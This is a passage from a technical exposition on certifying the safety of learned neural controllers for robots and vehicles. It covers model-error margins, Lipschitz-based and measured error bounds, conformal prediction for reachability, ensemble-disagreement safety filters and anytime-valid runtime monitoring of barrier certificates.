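A single number L describes the worst separation anywhere in the state space, even if the loop pulls states together almost everywhere. Rerunning the proof avoids this pessimism. The engineer replaces the hull rule with

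x(t+1) = λ_1F_1(x(t)) + … + λ_mF_m(x(t)) + d(t), with |d(t)| ≤ ε

and verifies the controller against every choice of weights and every error d. For the box claim this is trivial: at each step, the software subtracts ε from every lower bound and adds ε to every upper bound. The verifier then works out for itself how each error grows or shrinks later on.

For the vehicle, the lowest position that the enlarged hull allows follows q′ = 2q + 0.2 − ε, which gives 7(0.2 − ε) at the post. This stays above 0.25 for any ε up to 0.16, whereas the certificate's limit is 0.1. The drift bound also gives 0.16, because this system doubles distances everywhere, so L = 2 is exact.

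Enlarging the hull also gives it volume in every direction, even when the ensemble has too few members for the number of coordinates.

The new proof can fail where the old one succeeded, because if ε is large, the enlarged sets soon reach the unsafe states. Most of the practical difficulty is therefore in finding an ε that is both small and justified.

### Bounds from dense data

Zhou and colleagues derive their error bound from a Lipschitz constant K_f for the real plant and another, K_φ, for the learned model. Suppose every state and action lies within a distance d of some recorded sample, and the model's error at the samples is at most a. Between a new state and the nearest sample, the plant's output changes by at most K_f d and the model's by at most K_φ d, so

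error ≤ K_f d + a + K_φ d

For the unicycle, the values were K_f = 45, K_φ = 108, d = 0.0001 and a = 0.007, which give the 0.0223 above.

If its premises are true, this bound holds at every state, as both the margin and the drift calculation require. But it needs an enormous amount of data. Zhou and colleagues used 9 million samples for an oscillator with two state variables, and they tested only low-dimensional systems. Suppose the pendulum's angle, velocity and torque each range from 0 to 1. An even grid with a sample within 0.0001 of every point needs about 650 billion samples. If the controller is frozen, only the torques it chooses matter, and 50 million samples are enough. For a drone with 12 state variables, even a grid with a sample within 0.1 of every point needs about 7 × 10¹⁴ samples.

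The constant K_f is harder to justify than the data. Zhou and colleagues assume it is known, and they could compute it for the simulated unicycle from the true equations. Nobody can do this for a plant whose equations are unknown. No finite constant exists where static friction or contact makes the velocity jump.

Two later methods let the bound vary with the state. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) trains a network to bound the gap at sampled states and actions, then adds a Lipschitz term to extend the bound to the whole state space. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) allows for noise and bounds the gap to the average next state with a stated confidence, so the state after a single noisy step can still fall outside the bound.

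Both methods estimate the Lipschitz constants from data, and the estimates can be too low if the samples miss the steepest place, which may be the contact the engineer is worried about. Their theorems also cover the difference between a mathematical model and a simulator, so the difference between the simulator and the machine needs separate evidence.

### Measured gaps

Akella and colleagues avoid Lipschitz constants by taking the largest error among randomly sampled transitions. For their wheeled robot, the largest error in 600 samples was 0.198. With 95% confidence, the probability that a new sample exceeds this value is at most 0.5%, and a further 1,800 samples were consistent with that bound. For the four-legged robot they had only 100 samples, so the bound on this probability was 3%. The controllers they then chose in simulation succeeded in 40 additional runs on the first robot and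 10 on the second.

A gap of 0.198 is too large for a worst-case proof. The figure combines position in metres with heading in radians, and one step of the wheeled robot lasts 0.033 seconds. With L = 1, an error of that size at every step allows a drift of almost 4 after 20 steps, or two thirds of a second, in an arena 3.2 metres long. Akella and colleagues could work with this gap because they sampled errors at random within the bound, so the errors partly cancelled.

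The guarantee is also limited to single steps. For complete runs, the engineer needs a bound on the largest residual in each run, which conformal prediction can supply.

### Conformal prediction

The engineer computes a score for each of n held-out cases, with larger scores for larger errors, and uses the score with rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counted from the smallest, as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up. A new case exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. This requires the new case to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that any order of the n + 1 cases would have been equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank.

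With 19 runs and α = 0.05, the rank is 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores. The earlier calculation needed 59 runs for a 5% bound. It gave 95% confidence in the particular threshold obtained, whereas the conformal guarantee averages over all sets of 19 runs the engineer might have recorded.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, apply this to complete runs of a neural controller. The plant is unknown and may be noisy, unlike the known neural plant in the 2024 work on verifying controllers. They train a single dynamics network instead of an ensemble and run it forward K steps from the starting state without using later measurements.

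The error at step t is the distance between this prediction and the real state after t steps. It includes all the error accumulated since the start, so the method measures the drift directly and needs neither L nor a Lipschitz constant of the plant.

A separate threshold for each step is not enough, because a run has to stay within its bounds at all K steps. One solution divides α among the steps. With α = 0.1 and K = 50, each step gets 0.002. With 1,000 calibration runs, this works for at most 100 steps, since beyond that the required rank exceeds 1,000. The alternative, which Ma and colleagues take from earlier work by Cleaveland and colleagues, gives the whole run one score:

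max(w_1s_1, …, w_Ks_K)

Here s_t is the error at step t, and the weights w_t keep the larger errors late in a run from dominating. If the threshold for this score is q, the region at step t has radius q/w_t. Ma and colleagues used 100 of their 1,000 calibration runs to choose the weights and the other 900 to find q.

In the reachability step, the network predicts K states from a given start, and the verifier surrounds each one with its region. The start passes if none of the regions contains an unsafe state. Checking this only requires comparing numbers when the safety limits apply to single coordinates, and α,β-CROWN can handle more complicated limits.

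Finally, Ma and colleagues check N new random starts and record the share v that pass. Their Theorem 1 gives

P(safe for K steps) ≥ (v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

The square root allows for the finite number of starts, α for runs that leave their regions, and δ for an unlucky sample of starts. With the paper's values of N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.03. The guaranteed probability is then only 83% even if every start passes, and 40% if half pass.

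The theorem assumes that the regions contain the real run with probability 1 − α from every fixed start. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starts, so the runs that leave the regions could all begin at starts that passed. To account for this, the engineer can subtract α from the first factor instead of multiplying by 1 − α. This makes little difference for a controller that passes almost everywhere. The guarantee is still 83% if every start passes, but drops from 40% to 35% if half do.

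### Results in seven settings

Ma and colleagues tested the method in seven simulated settings: a pole on a cart, lane following, a drone in two and in three dimensions, a car that navigates among hazards (72 dimensions), a running robot called HalfCheetah, and a second version of the two-dimensional drone with a nonlinear distance limit. They compared their controllers with those from five established methods for safe reinforcement learning and applied the same verification to all of them.

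For the pole on a cart, none of the other controllers had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (one second), while the new controller had a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50. In both standard drone tasks, two of the other methods matched its verified horizons, but their drones had learned to hover more or less in place and earned almost no reward. The same happened with one method in the nonlinear drone task. In other tasks, including HalfCheetah, some methods earned more reward than the new controller but had much weaker safety guarantees.

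Part of the advantage comes from training. Ma and colleagues trained another network to predict the size of the model's errors, and penalised the controller when a predicted state, widened by that amount, came too close to an unsafe one, which the other methods did not do. Using a single score per run gave nearly the same result as dividing α among the steps in most settings, and did worse for the two-dimensional drone, because the errors of these trained systems were similar at every step.

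Doing 1,000 calibration runs on a real machine would be demanding, and if all of them were safe, that count alone would give a stronger guarantee without a model. But the conformal regions show which starting states are doubtful, and they help train a better controller before the final test.

### When the controller changes

Calibration runs are exchangeable with future runs only if the controller, the plant and the distribution of starting states stay the same. Retraining the controller breaks exchangeability, so the engineer has to record new runs after every change, as with the hull test.

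Adding a safety filter, which overrides the controller's action when it seems dangerous, also changes the controller, though less obviously. *When World Models Lie* points out that filtering can violate exchangeability if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions. Recording the calibration runs with the filter on avoids this problem.

Adding the payload also breaks exchangeability, even though the software is unchanged. Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the form of the plant's dynamics, but it does assume that the plant has not changed since the calibration runs.

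### Shape from the spread, size from held-out data

If the model is accurate in some parts of the state space and poor in others, a single ε for the whole space is looser than necessary where the model is accurate. In the pendulum study by Wang and colleagues, a constant conformal bound left no certified states. An ensemble's spread can be used to vary the bound, because it is usually larger where the model is worse.

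Let μ_j be the members' average prediction of coordinate j and σ_j their standard deviation, both at the current state and action. The score of a held-out transition is its largest error relative to the spread:

max over j of |x′_j − μ_j| / σ_j

If q is the conformal threshold for this score, the region for the next state is the box that extends qσ_j to either side of μ_j. The spread determines where the box is wide or narrow, and the held-out data determine how much to scale it. The box can extend beyond the range of the members' predictions, so it can contain a real state that all the members miss.

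Suppose that in 90% of held-out transitions the spread is 0.01 and the errors are evenly distributed from 0 to 0.03. In the other 10%, the spread is 0.1 and the errors are evenly distributed from 0 to 0.3. A constant bound needs to be 0.15 to reach 95% coverage. That is five times the largest error in the familiar, low-spread states, but half of the errors in the unfamiliar states exceed it. The scaled score is evenly distributed from 0 to 3 in both groups, so q is 2.85. Multiplying q by the spread gives bounds of 0.0285 and 0.285, each of which covers 95% of its group.

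A real ensemble's spread tracks its error less reliably. In the earlier pendulum example with a shared error, the real velocity is 8.5 standard deviations from the members' average. If such errors are common in the held-out data, q rises to about 8.5 and the region covers them, but the boxes elsewhere are unnecessarily wide. If they are rare, the overall coverage can be 95% while the region misses nearly every transition in the part of the state space where they occur. Tangsali and colleagues' airflow networks had this weakness on the least familiar car bodies.

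The score also becomes very large where the members agree almost perfectly, because σ is then close to zero. A minimum value for σ prevents this. Ma and colleagues do something similar in a training loss that divides the prediction error by a width from their error network and uses a small constant as the minimum width.

To turn this into a safety guarantee, the engineer takes the largest score in each complete run, computes q from those values, and reruns the box proof with the scaled boxes. The verifier can compute μ and σ from the members' outputs as part of the network. If the proof succeeds for every start, a new run is safe for K steps with probability at least 1 − α, because it stays inside the boxes with at least that probability. This version needs no second sample of starts because the proof covers them all.

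### Staying where the members agree

An engineer can keep the plant away from states where large errors are likely, instead of allowing for those errors. The 2025 filter by Seo and colleagues does this by treating states with high disagreement as failures. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle while a controller is still learning.

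Their filter learns entirely inside an ensemble model. At each state it outputs a boundary between allowed and forbidden actions and replaces the controller's action with the nearest allowed one. The filter loses reward if the simulated run fails or enters a region where the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. It also receives a small penalty for forbidding more actions than necessary. The real system then runs under this filter, the new recordings improve the model, and the permitted region grows.

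Eisele and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that must carry its pole to a goal near the physical limits, and on a walking robot with 17 state variables. Their method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the other methods. The cart failed at most once in each of ten training runs. The permitted region grew less on the walker, which they list as a limitation in high dimensions. They also state that safety carries over to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout the permitted region.

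Disagreement can also be a reason to reject a change to a safety filter. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025) adjusts the parameter that determines how quickly a robot may approach the edge of its safe set. An ensemble predicts how safe each candidate value would be over the next few moments, and the method rejects candidates on which the members disagree too much. These members predict safety outcomes instead of next states, so they are not candidate plants.

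All of this assumes that agreement between ensemble members indicates accuracy, but members can agree on a wrong answer. *When World Models Lie* gives an example with a simulated car. The model learned from 1,500 runs on ordinary ground, and the test added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The disagreement score was no higher inside the zone than outside, and stayed below its alarm threshold until the car crashed. The measured prediction error, however, rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone.

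A filter based on disagreement can also be too conservative. In a simulated task with a robot arm, such a filter had the fewest failures when the test conditions changed, but it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled before finishing.

The method in *When World Models Lie* therefore adjusts its error bound using errors measured as the robot runs. It raises the bound after an error that exceeds it and gradually lowers it otherwise. Its theorem limits the share of steps at which the error exceeds the bound, without assuming anything about when those steps occur. With the settings for the simulated arm, the error exceeds the bound on at most 47% of steps in a 100-step run, with at least 95% probability. A few such steps at the wrong moment are enough to cause a crash, so the guarantee supports early intervention but cannot replace a bound that holds at every step.

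### Monitoring the certificate during operation

For a deterministic certificate, a monitor can compute the residual after every step. If the residual exceeds ε by more than sensor error can explain, the plant has left the set the proof covers. The plant may still be safe, but the certificate no longer guarantees it.

With noise, a single bad step proves nothing, because even a valid certificate allows h to fall or B to rise occasionally. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test whether a probabilistic barrier function B rises on average, which a valid one never does in their setting. Their monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. At each step it multiplies the score by

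1 + b · (B(new state) − B(old state))

where b is a nonnegative bet, chosen before the new state is known and never larger than 1/B(old state). The monitor bets more after B has been rising. If the certificate is valid, the score does not rise on average either, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The monitor can check after every step without increasing this false-alarm rate, and it needs no model of the plant.

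It needs time to gather evidence. If B starts at 0.1 and rises without interruption to 1, the value at which the plant may be unsafe, the limit on the bets keeps the score to at most 10, below the alarm threshold of 20 for α = 0.05. This is consistent with the certificate, which already allows a 10% chance of leaving the safe set when B starts at 0.1. An alarm can also occur without danger. In one benchmark, 47% of runs raised an alarm after a change in the environment, and none left the safe set.

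Cao and colleagues also tried the monitor on a robot arm under a pretrained controller that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands and a constant push on the hand, and applied a protective stop at each alarm. The stops reduced the number of faulty runs that left the permitted workspace from 83 of 180 to 19. To get earlier alarms, they lowered the threshold at the start of each run, which raised the bound on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard threshold, 40 runs left the workspace. Many of the exits that the monitor missed happened within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated.

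A protective stop suits a robot arm because its brakes lock the joints. An inverted pendulum falls when its motor stops, so its monitor has to switch to a backup controller instead. That controller needs its own guarantee, which must hold for a plant whose behavior has just differed from the model's predictions.
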